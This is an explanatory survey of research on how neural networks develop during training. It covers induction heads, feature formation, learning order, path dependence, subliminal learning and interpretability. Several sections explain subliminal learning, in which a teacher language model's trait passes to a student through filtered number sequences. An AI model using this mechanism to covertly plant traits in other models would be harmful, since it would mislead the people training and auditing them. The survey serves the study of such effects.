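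*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied 34 transformers during training. It measured in-context learning as the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. In models with more than one layer, this drop grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed constant. A drop of 0.4 means that the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same period of training.

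One-layer models developed no induction heads and little in-context learning, which is expected if the mechanism needs two heads in succession. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a token's key could include information about the previous token, one-layer models also improved at in-context learning, and deeper models improved earlier than before. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all their in-context learning. For large models, the only evidence was that induction heads formed at the same time as in-context learning improved, based on only about 15 checkpoints.

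Later work has qualified the role of induction heads in large models. "In-context learning" can also mean few-shot learning, in which a model learns a task from a few examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, removed heads from 12 language models and found that few-shot learning depends mainly on function-vector heads, whose activations encode the task the examples illustrate. Many of these heads started out as induction heads during training, so Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction makes the more complex function-vector mechanism easier to learn.

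By contrast, *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that few-shot learning got worse after removing the 1% or 3% of heads that behaved most like induction heads. Blocking only these heads' induction pattern did about as much harm or more. These findings and the earlier result could both be right if some heads act as both induction heads and function-vector heads, or if function-vector heads rely on induction heads.

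### In-context learning that fades

A stage can also be temporary. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers to label handwritten characters. Each input contained two labelled characters, followed by a third to label. One of the first two always belonged to the same class as the third, and each class kept the same label throughout training, so a network could either copy the label from the matching character or use the label it had learned from earlier inputs.

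Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels in the input to find out which the network did. Early in training, it gave the swapped label, so it was copying from the matching character. Later it gave the label it had learned for that class. It still needed the right label to be in the input, and performed barely above chance without it. It had learned to look for the remembered label among the two in the input and copy it.

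During this switch, the first-layer heads changed from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one, while the second-layer heads hardly changed. The two strategies therefore share part of their mechanism, which helps explain why the temporary one appears. When the researchers assigned labels at random in each input, so that only copying from the matching character could work, a new network made almost no progress for a long time. It learned quickly once they gave it the second-layer weights of a network that had finished the ordinary training.

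Whether in-context learning fades depends on the data. It persisted in both the small networks and 12-layer transformers when the matching character and the character to label were identical images.

### When features form in Pythia

*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2026) used crosscoders to follow features during training. It analysed a middle layer in each of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, at 32 checkpoints between step 0 and step 143,000.

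Some features, mostly for specific tokens, were present before training. They weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered and then slowly declined. Most other features began to form around step 1,000, after the models had largely learned the frequencies of tokens and pairs of tokens. This timing is approximate because Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000. Around the same time, most features also turned almost at right angles to their earlier directions.

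Once formed, most features remained for more than 60% of the checkpoints. A feature that forms at step 1,000 can remain for at most 66% of them, because only 21 of the 32 checkpoints date from that step or later.

In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which are active when a token recurs and help to predict what followed it before, mostly appeared later, between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order fits how an induction head works, because it needs information about previous tokens.

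However, these dates are much later than those of Olsson and colleagues. Pythia trains on about 2 million tokens per step, so their range of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens corresponds to steps 1,250 to 2,500. One possible reason for the difference is that a single induction head can copy any token, while many induction features may be more specialised. For example, one of Ge and colleagues' late features responds to names of variables that appeared earlier in a computer program.

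A language model also rated the complexity of 100 features from 1 to 5. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31, so complexity accounts for about 10% of the variation in timing. The evidence for a general order from simple to complex is therefore much weaker for individual features than for *n*-grams.

### Why stronger patterns come first

Deep linear networks give one reason to expect a common order. They have no ReLU or similar function, so each layer only multiplies and adds. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), Saxe and colleagues worked out how these networks learn.

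The relation between inputs and outputs in the data splits into separate components, each with a strength *s*. When a network learns the properties of living things, for example, the difference between plants and animals belongs to a strong component because it affects many properties, and the difference between robins and canaries to a weak one because it affects few.

In a network with one hidden layer, each component passes through an incoming weight *a* and an outgoing weight *b*, so the network has learned it to the extent u = ab. Training increases each weight in proportion to the other weight and to the remaining error, s − u. If *a* and *b* start out equal, this gives

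du/dt = 2u(s − u)/τ

where τ is larger the smaller the steps of the optimiser. Learning is slow at first because *u* is small, then speeds up, and slows again as *u* approaches *s*. The time it takes to get from a starting value u₀ to a value *u* is

t = (τ/2s) ln [u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u))]

For example, take τ = 1,000 steps and two components that both start at u₀ = 0.001:

| Strength of component | 10% learned | 50% learned | 90% learned |
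|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | step 762 | step 1,037 | step 1,311 |
| 1 | step 2,355 | step 3,453 | step 4,552 |

The network has learned 90% of the strong component before it has learned 2% of the weak one, so training seems to have two stages. Without a hidden layer, each component would have only one weight, and du/dt would be (s − u)/τ. Starting from zero, the network would learn half of each component by step 693, whatever the component's strength. The stages therefore depend on the architecture as well as the data.

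Starting weights affect the timing more easily than the order. The weak component would have to start at about 0.11, over 100 times the original 0.001, to be half learned as soon as the strong one. But if the strengths were 1.1 and 1, starting the weaker component at 0.0018 would reverse the order. Networks trained on modular addition are similarly sensitive to their starting weights, since the task hardly favours any frequency over the others.

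The solution assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and that the starting weights keep the components separate. In Saxe and colleagues' simulations, it was also a very good approximation when the starting weights were small and random. *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (2019) measured how many steps ordinary networks needed to learn a fixed share of each component. Weaker components took longer, and results for nonlinear networks were similar.

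Stronger components are learned first in all data that meet these assumptions, but the data determine which components are strong. This rule can't be applied directly to transformers, though a similar explanation may work for them. Word frequencies affect every prediction, while a particular five-word sequence affects very few. In *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026), transformers learned to predict the last token of sentences from an artificial grammar. They first used the two preceding tokens and then learned the grammar's rules in stages. The paper explains these stages by how strongly the last token correlates with different parts of the sentence.

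### Stages as moves between solutions

Singular learning theory explains stages by a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. It describes an ideal Bayesian learner, which considers all possible settings of the weights at once and gives more probability to those that fit the data. Consider a region of similar settings whose best loss is *L*. After *n* examples, the region's probability is higher the lower its free energy, which is approximately

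F = nL + λ log n

The number λ is the local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity. It is low if the weights can change in many ways with little effect on the loss. Suppose a network has one weight *w* and its lowest loss is at *w* = 0. If the loss is *w*², making the maximum allowed loss 10,000 times smaller makes the range of allowed weights 100 times narrower. If the loss is *w*⁴, the range becomes only 10 times narrower. The coefficient is 1/2 in the first case and 1/4 in the second.

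Now suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and λ = 10, while a complex one has a loss of 0.49 and λ = 50:

| Number of examples | Free energy of simple solution | Free energy of complex solution |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,092 | 5,361 |
| 100,000 | 50,115 | 49,576 |

With 10,000 examples, the learner selects the simple solution, because the complex one's small gain in accuracy doesn't make up for its added complexity. At about 43,000 examples, it switches to the complex one. Such a switch would look like a stage of training in which the loss falls and λ rises.

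Unlike this ideal learner, ordinary training follows a single network and changes its weights in small steps. Researchers can estimate λ at the checkpoints of real networks. They usually derive predictions from the ideal learner and test them on networks trained in the ordinary way, according to *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025). *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) reports that experiments have confirmed the theory for Bayesian learning in small models. It cites two 2025 studies that connect λ with stages in ordinary training, including in transformers, but describes this connection as a conjecture. Even if the conjecture holds, a rise in λ would show that the network had become more complex, but not which mechanism had formed.

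### How far order and timing agree

For *n*-grams, the order is the same in every comparison by Chang and colleagues and by Michaelov and colleagues, but the timing varies:

| What differs between the networks | Timing of the *n*-gram stages |
|---|---|
| Seed | Almost the same |
| Architecture, with the same data in the same order | Similar, with a correlation between predictions of at least 0.93 from step 80 |
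| Size | Larger models are generally earlier in Pythia, but later in a family based on GPT-2 |
| Collection of English text | Fewer steps on OpenWebText than on the Pile, though other training settings also differ |

The loss on an individual token can change in similar ways during separate training runs. Chang and colleagues found that a typical token's loss curve in one run was more similar to its curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93% of other tokens. The runs' predictions were most similar at the unigram stage, diverged slightly until the 5-gram stage, and then became more similar again.

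The comparison of architectures covers only early training. Michaelov and colleagues trained their Mamba and RWKV models on about 2 billion tokens, fewer than the 2.5 billion after which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form. Both text collections are also in English, so they have similar word frequencies and many of the same common phrases.

For artificial grammars, the order is disputed. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) reports that transformers learned the most abstract, global statistics first and more local dependencies later. The models over-generalised at first, and later training gradually corrected this. That seems to contradict the study in which transformers began with the two preceding tokens. But a statistic can be both abstract and simple, as with overall word frequencies, which are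 global and also the simplest statistic. Training the same networks on both grammars and applying both sets of measurements would help settle this.

### Order without dependence

If all networks of some kind go through the same stages, that part of their training history is general, and one can describe it without knowing the seed. But a common order doesn't show that the early stages affect the finished network. A deep linear network, for example, learns the strong components of its data first, but if they were missing, it would still learn the weak ones at the same point in training and to the same extent.

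Induction heads depend on heads that attend to the previous token. This would be true of the finished mechanism even if both kinds of head formed at the same time, so it doesn't show that one forms before the other.

Singh and colleagues first trained a network on data that it could solve only with remembered labels, then switched to the ordinary data. If they switched early, the network copied labels from matching characters for a while before returning to remembered labels, but if they switched late, it never copied from matching characters. The network's history determined whether this temporary stage occurred, though the network ended up using remembered labels in both cases. To find out whether an early structure shapes the finished network, researchers have to prevent it from forming, or change the order of the data, and then compare the results.

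## Does a finished network keep traces of the route by which it was trained?

When two networks receive the same data in different orders, any difference between them may only reflect what each was trained on last. Training on new data tends to damage what a network learned from older data, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. A network that learns French and then German may therefore be better at German than one that learns them in the reverse order. Path dependence requires a difference that remains after both networks have had the same final training.

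### Reversed beginnings and identical endings

One can isolate path dependence by giving two networks the same starting weights, training them on two datasets in opposite orders, and then training both on a third, with the same examples in the same batches. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, did this with small convolutional networks and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. One network in each pair trained on the digits 0–4 and then on 5–9, and the other in the reverse order. Both then trained on the same 50,000 images of all ten digits. Mutlu reset the optimiser before this last phase, so the earlier training could affect it only through the weights.

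Mutlu compared the networks using a history score, defined as 1 minus the average CKA of two hidden layers. In 16 of 20 pairs, within 10,000 updates of common training (about 26 passes through the data), both networks classified at least 97% of the test images correctly and their accuracies differed by at most 0.2 percentage points. When these 16 pairs first met this criterion, their mean history score was 0.139 (range 0.103 to 0.212). In a longer experiment with five pairs, the mean rose from 0.153 after 10,000 updates to 0.190 after 50,000. With so few pairs the rise could be due to chance, but the difference between the networks showed no sign of fading.

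In these experiments each early phase trained only half of the network's outputs, which might have caused the effect. Mutlu therefore ran five more pairs in which both early phases contained all ten digits, upright in one phase and turned by 90 degrees in the other. The mean score at matched accuracy was 0.162. Inflated CKA is not a serious problem here either, because with 2,000 test images, pure noise would have a CKA of only about 0.03 for layers that give 64 numbers per image and 0.06 for layers that give 128.

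The networks also differed in their outputs. After 10,000 common updates, the two networks in a pair misclassified 1.4% and 1.5% of the test images on average. If they never misclassified the same image, they would disagree on about 2.9% of images, and Mutlu reports disagreement on 2.7%. If these figures refer to the same images, the networks were about equally accurate but shared very few mistakes.

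### Does the order of the tasks matter?

Because training can amplify small differences, two networks with the same starting weights and the same order of tasks may still end up different if the examples within each task arrive in different batches. Mutlu reports no such comparison, so we don't know what history score it would give. If the score were 0.03, most of the 0.139 would come from reversing the tasks. If it were 0.14, the finished networks would still depend on their route, but reversing the tasks would matter no more than reshuffling the examples.

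Another of Mutlu's tests gives some evidence that task order itself has an effect. Mutlu froze the finished networks and trained a new linear classifier on one hidden layer of each. With 25 labelled images per digit, the classifier was 1.0 percentage point more accurate on networks that had trained on 0–4 first. This advantage fell to 0.6 points with 50 images per digit, 0.3 with 100 and 0.1 with 500. Random differences between batches would help each order equally often, so a consistent advantage for one order would have to come from the tasks. But only the 50-image difference was statistically significant. When Mutlu repeated that test with five classifiers per network and averaged the results, the same order did better in 15 of the 20 pairs.

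With 500 images per digit, the two training histories gave equivalent results by Mutlu's criterion of half a percentage point. Both networks therefore contain nearly the same information about the digits in a form that a linear classifier can use, although they arrange it differently.

How long such differences last may depend on the training settings. Mutlu used no weight decay, which penalises large weights. Once a network fits nearly all its training examples, the remaining error changes its weights very little, and without weight decay nothing else makes two different solutions more alike. The learning rate also seems to matter. After 50,000 common updates, the mean score was 0.190 with a learning rate of 0.05 and 0.155 with a rate of 0.04. The networks have only about 420,000 weights and the task is easy, so we can't tell from these results how large the effect would be in a modern language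 model.

Early training can also affect a network's mechanism. For example, transformers that had first learned to predict parity later used parity to track permutations.

### When early training limits later learning

The difference between Mutlu's networks may persist partly because some neurons stop learning. If a ReLU neuron's sum is negative for every input, its output is always zero. Small changes to its incoming weights then have no effect on the error, so training does not change them. A variant called LeakyReLU multiplies negative sums by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero, so such a neuron can keep learning. At a learning rate of 0.04, the mean history score after 50,000 updates was 0.155 with ReLU and 0.115 with LeakyReLU.

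The score fell in all five pairs, but five pairs are too few for a firm conclusion. The reduction of 0.040 is also hardly larger than the difference of 0.035 between the two learning rates.

In 2019, Achille and colleagues reported that image networks have critical periods, early stages of training when poor data can permanently limit what they learn later. Similarly, a kitten's sight can remain impaired if one eye is blocked early in life. The researchers trained networks on blurred pictures first and then on sharp ones. If the blur lasted beyond an early stage, the networks remained less accurate than networks trained only on sharp pictures, even after long training on sharp pictures. Turning the early pictures upside down did no comparable damage.

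In 2020, Ash and Adams compared a network trained on half of a data set and then on all of it with a network trained on all of it from random weights. Both fitted the training data, but the network trained in two phases did worse on new examples. Shrinking its weights and adding a little noise before the second phase removed most of the disadvantage.

The harm can also accumulate. In 2024, Dohare and colleagues found that networks trained on long series of tasks gradually became worse at learning new ones. Occasionally resetting a small share of rarely used neurons prevented this. Two networks could therefore give the same outputs but differ in how well they learn new tasks.

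### How recently a language model learned something

The order of training can also leave a trace in how a single network represents things it learned at different times. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, trained Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on questions and answers about 16,000 famous people, in six stages that each covered different people. Every person had a random alias, such as a meaningless string of letters, so the model could not use what it already knew about them. They then recorded the model's activations for a new question about each alias and averaged them over the aliases from each stage.

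The six averages lay in the order of training along one direction in activation space. The researchers calculated this direction from the difference between the first and last stages, which puts those two at opposite ends but doesn't fix the order of the other four. The direction also gave the right order in two further runs, which had different aliases and were not used to calculate it.

A linear probe distinguished people from the first and last training stages with over 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, even for people not used to train it. Neighbouring stages were harder to distinguish, especially early ones. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues mixed all the data from the start, the probe's accuracy was 50%, so the aliases themselves did not reveal the stage.

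The direction mostly reflects how recently the model trained on a person. Training the model again on an earlier stage moved that stage's average to the most recent end. The amount of training also matters, since 15 passes through a stage moved its average further than the usual five. Differences in activation size or in the model's confidence didn't fully explain the pattern. With extra training, the model could also learn to report an alias's stage, with about 80% accuracy for aliases left out of that training.

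In the test most similar to Mutlu's, the researchers followed the six stages with 30 passes through all the data in random order. The probe's accuracy for the first and last stages fell from over 90% to about 63%, mostly within the first few passes. An accuracy of 63% gives only a weak clue about any one person, but the six stages' averages were still in the right order. By then, the model had trained on all the people equally recently, so the trace cannot reflect recency alone. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that it remained because training doesn't remove distinctions that have no effect on the error.

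The order in which a model saw its training texts also leaves traces in its outputs. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), Kuditipudi and colleagues use these traces to test whether a model descends from a particular training run. If the developer shuffled the training texts at random, the probabilities that an unrelated model gives them can depend on their order only by chance. A model that tends to give higher probabilities to texts from late in the run therefore probably descends from that run.

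Such a test can detect very faint traces. For an unrelated model and *n* texts, the correlation between position and probability has a standard deviation of about 1/√*n*. With 100,000 texts this is about 0.003, so a correlation of 0.02 would be more than six standard deviations from zero. A trace can therefore identify a training run even if it hardly affects what the model can do.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

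Some traces appear only when a network trains further. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave one language model, the teacher, a trait such as a love of cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers, then trained a second model, the student, on the rest. The student sometimes acquired the love of cats too. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model.

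Cloud and colleagues explained this by considering a single small training step. Suppose the two networks start with the same weights, and training on the trait changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. The teacher's outputs for some unrelated input then change by about JΔ, where J is a table of how much each output changes with each weight. The student now takes one step of gradient descent to reduce half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. This changes its weights by

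δ = ηJᵀJΔ

where η is the learning rate. The inner product of the two changes is

Δ · δ = η‖JΔ‖²

This can't be negative, and it is zero only if the teacher's outputs for the unrelated input did not change. Otherwise, the student's weights move partly in the same direction as the teacher's. If the teacher's change was a single step of gradient descent on the trait, the student's step also reduces the student's error on the trait.

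For example, in a network with two weights, the trait score might rise by 3 for each unit of the first weight and by 1 for each unit of the second. Training on the trait might then raise the teacher's weights by 0.3 and 0.1. If an unrelated output rises by 1 for each unit of the first weight and falls by 1 for each unit of the second, this training also raises that output by 0.2. Training a student with the same starting weights to match that output, at a learning rate of 0.5, changes its weights by 0.1 and −0.1. Its trait score then rises by 3 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.2. But in a student with different starting weights, the trait score might rise by 1 for each unit of the first weight and by 3 for each unit of the second, so the same step would lower it by 0.2.

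The proof covers only the student's first step and small changes to the teacher. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that a larger change makes the teacher's signal clearer at first but can reduce the share of the change that a student recovers over many steps.

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested what happens after the first step. The teacher network learned to classify MNIST digits with ten of its 13 outputs. The other three, which *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) calls ghost outputs, played no part in its training. The student had the same starting weights as the teacher and was trained only to match the teacher's three ghost outputs on images of random noise. Although it had never received a picture of a digit, it classified 55% of digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy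 ranged from 26% to 76% across 100 seeds.

On average, 78% of the student's steps pointed at least slightly in a direction that improved digit classification. The average cosine between the step and that direction was 0.0075, which is small but about four times the typical size for random directions in a space of 270,000 weights. When Kitkana and Arora removed this shared component from every step, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student matched the ghost outputs as well as before. The small overlap therefore caused nearly all of the effect.

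### Does the student need the teacher's starting weights?

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a finished network does keep traces of how it was trained. If the links between a trait and unrelated outputs don't come from the data, two networks will have the same links only if they started out alike. Some results fit this view. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that none of three animal preferences transferred between OLMo and Qwen, two families of language models. For example, Qwen named cats in 2.0% of its answers before training on numbers from an OLMo model with a preference for cats, and in 1.2% afterward.

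In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) separated the effect of starting weights from that of data order. They used 160-million-parameter versions of Pythia, all trained on the same collection of text. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers generated by a model without the preference.

| What teacher and student share | Students with a stronger preference than every control | Median increase in the animal's probability among these students |
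|---|---|---|
| Everything (same pretrained model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Shared starting weights strengthen the effect in Pythia, but they aren't necessary for it. Two models with the same starting weights but different data orders influence each other much less than a model influences a copy of itself, so the order of the pretraining data must have affected how the finished models respond to new data. As with Mutlu's networks, a much smaller change to the training run might have had the same result.

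In OLMo, shared starting weights made no clear difference. The median increase was 9.6 points within the same model, 2.1 between models that shared only their starting weights, 3.4 between models that shared only their text collection, and 2.5 between models that shared neither.

Part of the signal is how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same frequencies. This preserved 40–92% of the transfer within the same model in Pythia, but only 5–36% in four OLMo models. If models trained on similar text share some associations between numbers and animals, this could explain why preferences can pass between models with different starting weights.

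The one-step argument also gives the direction of the effect but not its size. Tang and colleagues repeated the experiment at many checkpoints of Pythia. Although in each run the teacher and student started from the same weights, transfer was weak at early checkpoints and rose sharply later in pretraining.

Subliminal learning also depends on the training method. Many of these experiments use LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect in Qwen was strongest when this added set was of medium size, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the prompt. One group of student models named wolves in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same introductory instructions as the training, but in only 12.9% without them, close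 to the original model's 8.9%.

Tang and colleagues observed transfer when they trained all the weights of a Pythia model, so LoRA is not always necessary. The two studies used different models, and Nief and colleagues prompted their teachers to have the preference, while Tang and colleagues trained theirs to have it. Because the effect is sensitive to these choices, a failure to transfer a trait is weak evidence that two models have different origins.

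### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks with practically identical outputs but very different internal organisation. Each network produces a single picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returning the pixel's colour. The network's whole behaviour can therefore be displayed as a picture, and so can the activations of each hidden neuron.

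One of the networks comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Visitors chose their favourites from 15 pictures, and an algorithm called NEAT produced the next generation by randomly changing the networks that generated them, sometimes adding neurons or connections. Visitors had no set target and could continue from pictures that others had published. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network as a series of ordinary layers without changing its computation. They then trained a second network, with the same layers but random starting weights, to reproduce the skull by gradient descent.

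In the Picbreeder network, the activation pictures become symmetrical in an early layer and stay that way. Some neurons correspond to the outline of the skull, and others to its eyes or mouth. In the network trained by gradient descent, the 12 layers before the output contain irregular patterns, and the left and right sides match only in the final picture. Kumar and colleagues call this organisation fractured, because separate parts of the network do what a single part could do, and entangled, because changing one aspect of the picture also changes unrelated aspects. They suspect that large AI models have the same problem.

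Their main test is the weight sweep, which varies one weight while keeping the others fixed and draws the picture for each value. In the Picbreeder network, one weight controls the height of the mouth and another makes the skull wink. In the other network, the sweeps distort the skull and almost always break its symmetry.

Two simple functions show how identical outputs can respond so differently:

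f(x) = w|x|
g(x) = w₁ReLU(x) + w₂ReLU(−x)

If all three weights are 2, both functions return 6 for x = 3 and for x = −3. Raising *w* to 3 changes both values of *f* to 9. Raising only w₁ to 3 changes *g* to 9 at x = 3 but leaves it at 6 at x = −3. *f* stays symmetrical when its weight changes because it uses the same weight for both sides, while *g* is symmetrical only when its two weights are equal.

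Kumar and colleagues expect fractured networks to be worse at learning related things, but weight sweeps don't test this directly, because training changes many weights at once. If *g* were trained on a steeper symmetrical curve, w₁ and w₂ would rise together and its output would stay symmetrical. The two networks would differ if the new examples covered only the right-hand side, because only *f* would then also change correctly on the left.

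The contrast between the networks doesn't seem to depend on the choice of individual weights. Kumar and colleagues selected typical sweeps that showed each network at its best, and published all the others. Sweeps of random combinations of weights showed a similar contrast. Kumar and colleagues also found fractured organisation in networks that used only ReLU, and in networks trained to draw a butterfly and an apple. But most of this evidence comes from judging three pictures by eye.

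### How much of the difference comes from the order?

Kumar and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the order in which the networks acquired their parts. Among the skull's ancestors, symmetry appeared first, then something like a face, and later a skull. Each new network inherited the structure of earlier ones. Gradient descent instead optimised directly for the skull.

But the two procedures differ in more than order. NEAT lets networks grow from a few neurons through random changes, and people choose among the results by taste. Gradient descent adjusts every weight of a large network from the start to reduce the error on a fixed picture. That network also takes its layers, and the function each neuron applies, from the evolved network, so its design suits the evolved solution. When Kumar and colleagues applied gradient descent to the original Picbreeder architecture, which has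 far fewer connections, it failed to reproduce the skull.

The weight sweeps may also favour the Picbreeder network. A sweep changes one weight and shows the resulting picture, much as NEAT changed weights and showed visitors the results. A network whose pictures became disordered after small changes would have had few attractive descendants. Breeding therefore selects for networks whose pictures stay orderly in a sweep, regardless of the sequence in which their features appeared, whereas gradient descent applies no such selection.

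Kumar and colleagues partly answer the objection that NEAT is responsible. In 2011, Woolley and Stanley used NEAT to reproduce Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets, with no people involved. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals. Kumar and colleagues take this as a hint that having no fixed target matters more than the choice of algorithm. But the experiment removed the visitors' choices as well as the open-ended search, and a larger network isn't necessarily more fractured.

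Mutlu's design could separate the effect of training order from that of other factors. One would use gradient descent to train networks with the same architecture and starting weights, some on the skull's ancestors in their original order and some on them in reverse. All the networks would then get the same final training on the skull. If only those that began with simple symmetrical patterns computed the two sides together, order would be the cause. Kumar and colleagues did not include this test in their comparison. They discuss better ordering of training data as a possible remedy but doubt that it would be enough.

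### Are large language models fractured?

For large models, Kumar and colleagues rely mostly on inconsistent behaviour as evidence. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 animals in all three attempts. GPT-4 didn't make this mistake, but they acknowledge that this doesn't show whether it has one method for all objects or several methods that all work. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace chosen numbers in a list but failed to replace chosen words in a sentence. This may be a sign of separate mechanisms, or of a single mechanism that fails when the result would be ungrammatical.

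The evidence from inside networks is mixed. Kumar and colleagues cite research on a transformer trained on the board game Othello, which tracked the board with many narrow rules instead of a few general ones. But gradient descent has also produced general mechanisms, such as addition by rotation and induction heads. The language models that Han and colleagues studied use some of the same neurons for tasks of the same kind.

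In *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, Thomas (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that training for predictive accuracy systematically produces fractured and entangled representations. Later parts of a network can compensate for disorder in earlier ones, so training for accuracy alone does not favour an orderly representation. But it does not favour a disorderly one either, so the result must depend on the inductive biases of the architecture and the learning rule. Thomas leaves experiments to future work.

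A direct test would be to train a model to do something new in one context and check whether it can do it in another. For example, one could teach a model to add in base 9 using only problems about chickens, then test it on problems about pencils. If the model has a single mechanism for addition, the new skill should carry over. Repeating the test on models trained on the same texts in different orders would show whether the order affects how much a model shares mechanisms between contexts.

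## Must one know how a network was trained in order to explain it?

Training can leave lasting traces in a network, but an explanation of what the network does need not mention them. Many researchers explain networks by examining only their final weights. Others object that such explanations are incomplete, or even unreliable, unless one also studies how the network developed.

### The case for the finished network

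A network's output depends only on its weights and its input. Training affects the output only by changing the weights, so two networks with identical weights respond identically to every input, however they were trained. Once we know the weights, the training history can't improve our prediction of an output or add a step to our account of how the network computes it.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes the advantages available to researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that looks for mechanisms inside networks. These researchers know every weight exactly and can compute any output, repeat any experiment perfectly and change any activation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that an explanation in this field should lead from input to output without gaps, and that its intermediate steps should match the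 network's activations. They distinguish such explanations from those that refer to a part's purpose. By this standard, an account of how a network adds two numbers can be complete without mentioning training.

A finished network contains everything that determines its outputs, but knowing its weights is not the same as understanding them. Someone could reproduce an answer by multiplying billions of numbers and still have no idea how the network solved the problem. Researchers may therefore need other evidence to make sense of the network.

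### The case for history

In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, criticises methods that look only at the finished network. She compares them to biology without evolution. A structure in a finished network may be a working part, a side effect of training, or a remnant that has lost its function, like the human tailbone. It may also have been needed for something else to develop, as sensitivity to light was for the eye.

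Saphra gives an example from research on loss basins that she did with Juneja and colleagues. They suspected that each group of text classifiers that generalised alike was trapped in its own basin. But one group might have been slower, and would have joined the other with more training. Checkpoints showed that networks near the centre of either group became more firmly attached to it over time, although some other networks moved to the better group. The researchers could not have ruled out the slower-training explanation from the final networks alone.

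Biderman and colleagues argue that a science of AI should explain why a model developed a behaviour, not just why it gave a certain output. Such a science would let researchers predict a model's properties before training ends, intervene when training goes wrong, and eventually design training to produce the properties they want. An account of a training process would also apply to every network the process produces, while an explanation of one finished network might apply only to that network. For this reason, Lillicrap and Kording wanted to characterise networks by their objective and learning rule.

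This last argument is a better reason to study several networks than to study how they develop. Researchers compared finished networks trained on modular addition with different seeds and found that they use different frequencies. To find out why, they had to study training.

### How a trait works and how it came about

Biologists distinguish between how a trait works now and how it came about. For example, the tawny-flanked prinia, an African bird, lays eggs whose markings differ from one female to the next. Experiments on living birds can show how a prinia uses the markings to recognise its own eggs, but explaining why the markings evolved requires evidence about the past. In *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, Saphra describes how early naturalists assumed the markings were camouflage. Later evidence showed that they evolved as a defence against cuckoo finches, which lay their eggs in prinia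 nests. When birds that face such parasites spread to islands without them, their eggs gradually lose their elaborate markings.

Saphra makes the same distinction for networks in an interview with Quanta Magazine, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025). She says most researchers want to know how a model works, while she wants to know why it works that way. The two questions are compatible, but answering one doesn't answer the other. For example, tracing which neurons produced a particular French sentence doesn't explain why training gave the model that mechanism.

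The two sides do conflict over whether a network uses a given structure. Researchers usually test this by removing the structure, but the result can mislead. Suppose a network adds three signals, 5, 3 and −3, to get an output of 5. The 3 comes from a neuron left over from early training, and the −3 from a neuron that later learned to cancel it. Removing the leftover neuron changes the output to 2, so it seems important, although the two neurons together contribute nothing. Removal can also make a useful neuron seem unimportant if another neuron carries the same signal.

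In both cases, one could find the answer in the finished network by removing the two neurons together. But a layer of 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs, and far more groups of three or more. Knowing which neurons formed first, or which formed together, could narrow the search. This history is only evidence, however, because whether the network uses a structure depends on its present weights.

### Neurons that respond to one class

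In networks that classify images, some neurons respond mainly to one class, such as cats. They seem to offer an easy explanation of how the network recognises cats. Researchers measure this with a selectivity index:

selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b)

Here *a* is the neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most, and *b* is its average for all other classes. A neuron that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5.

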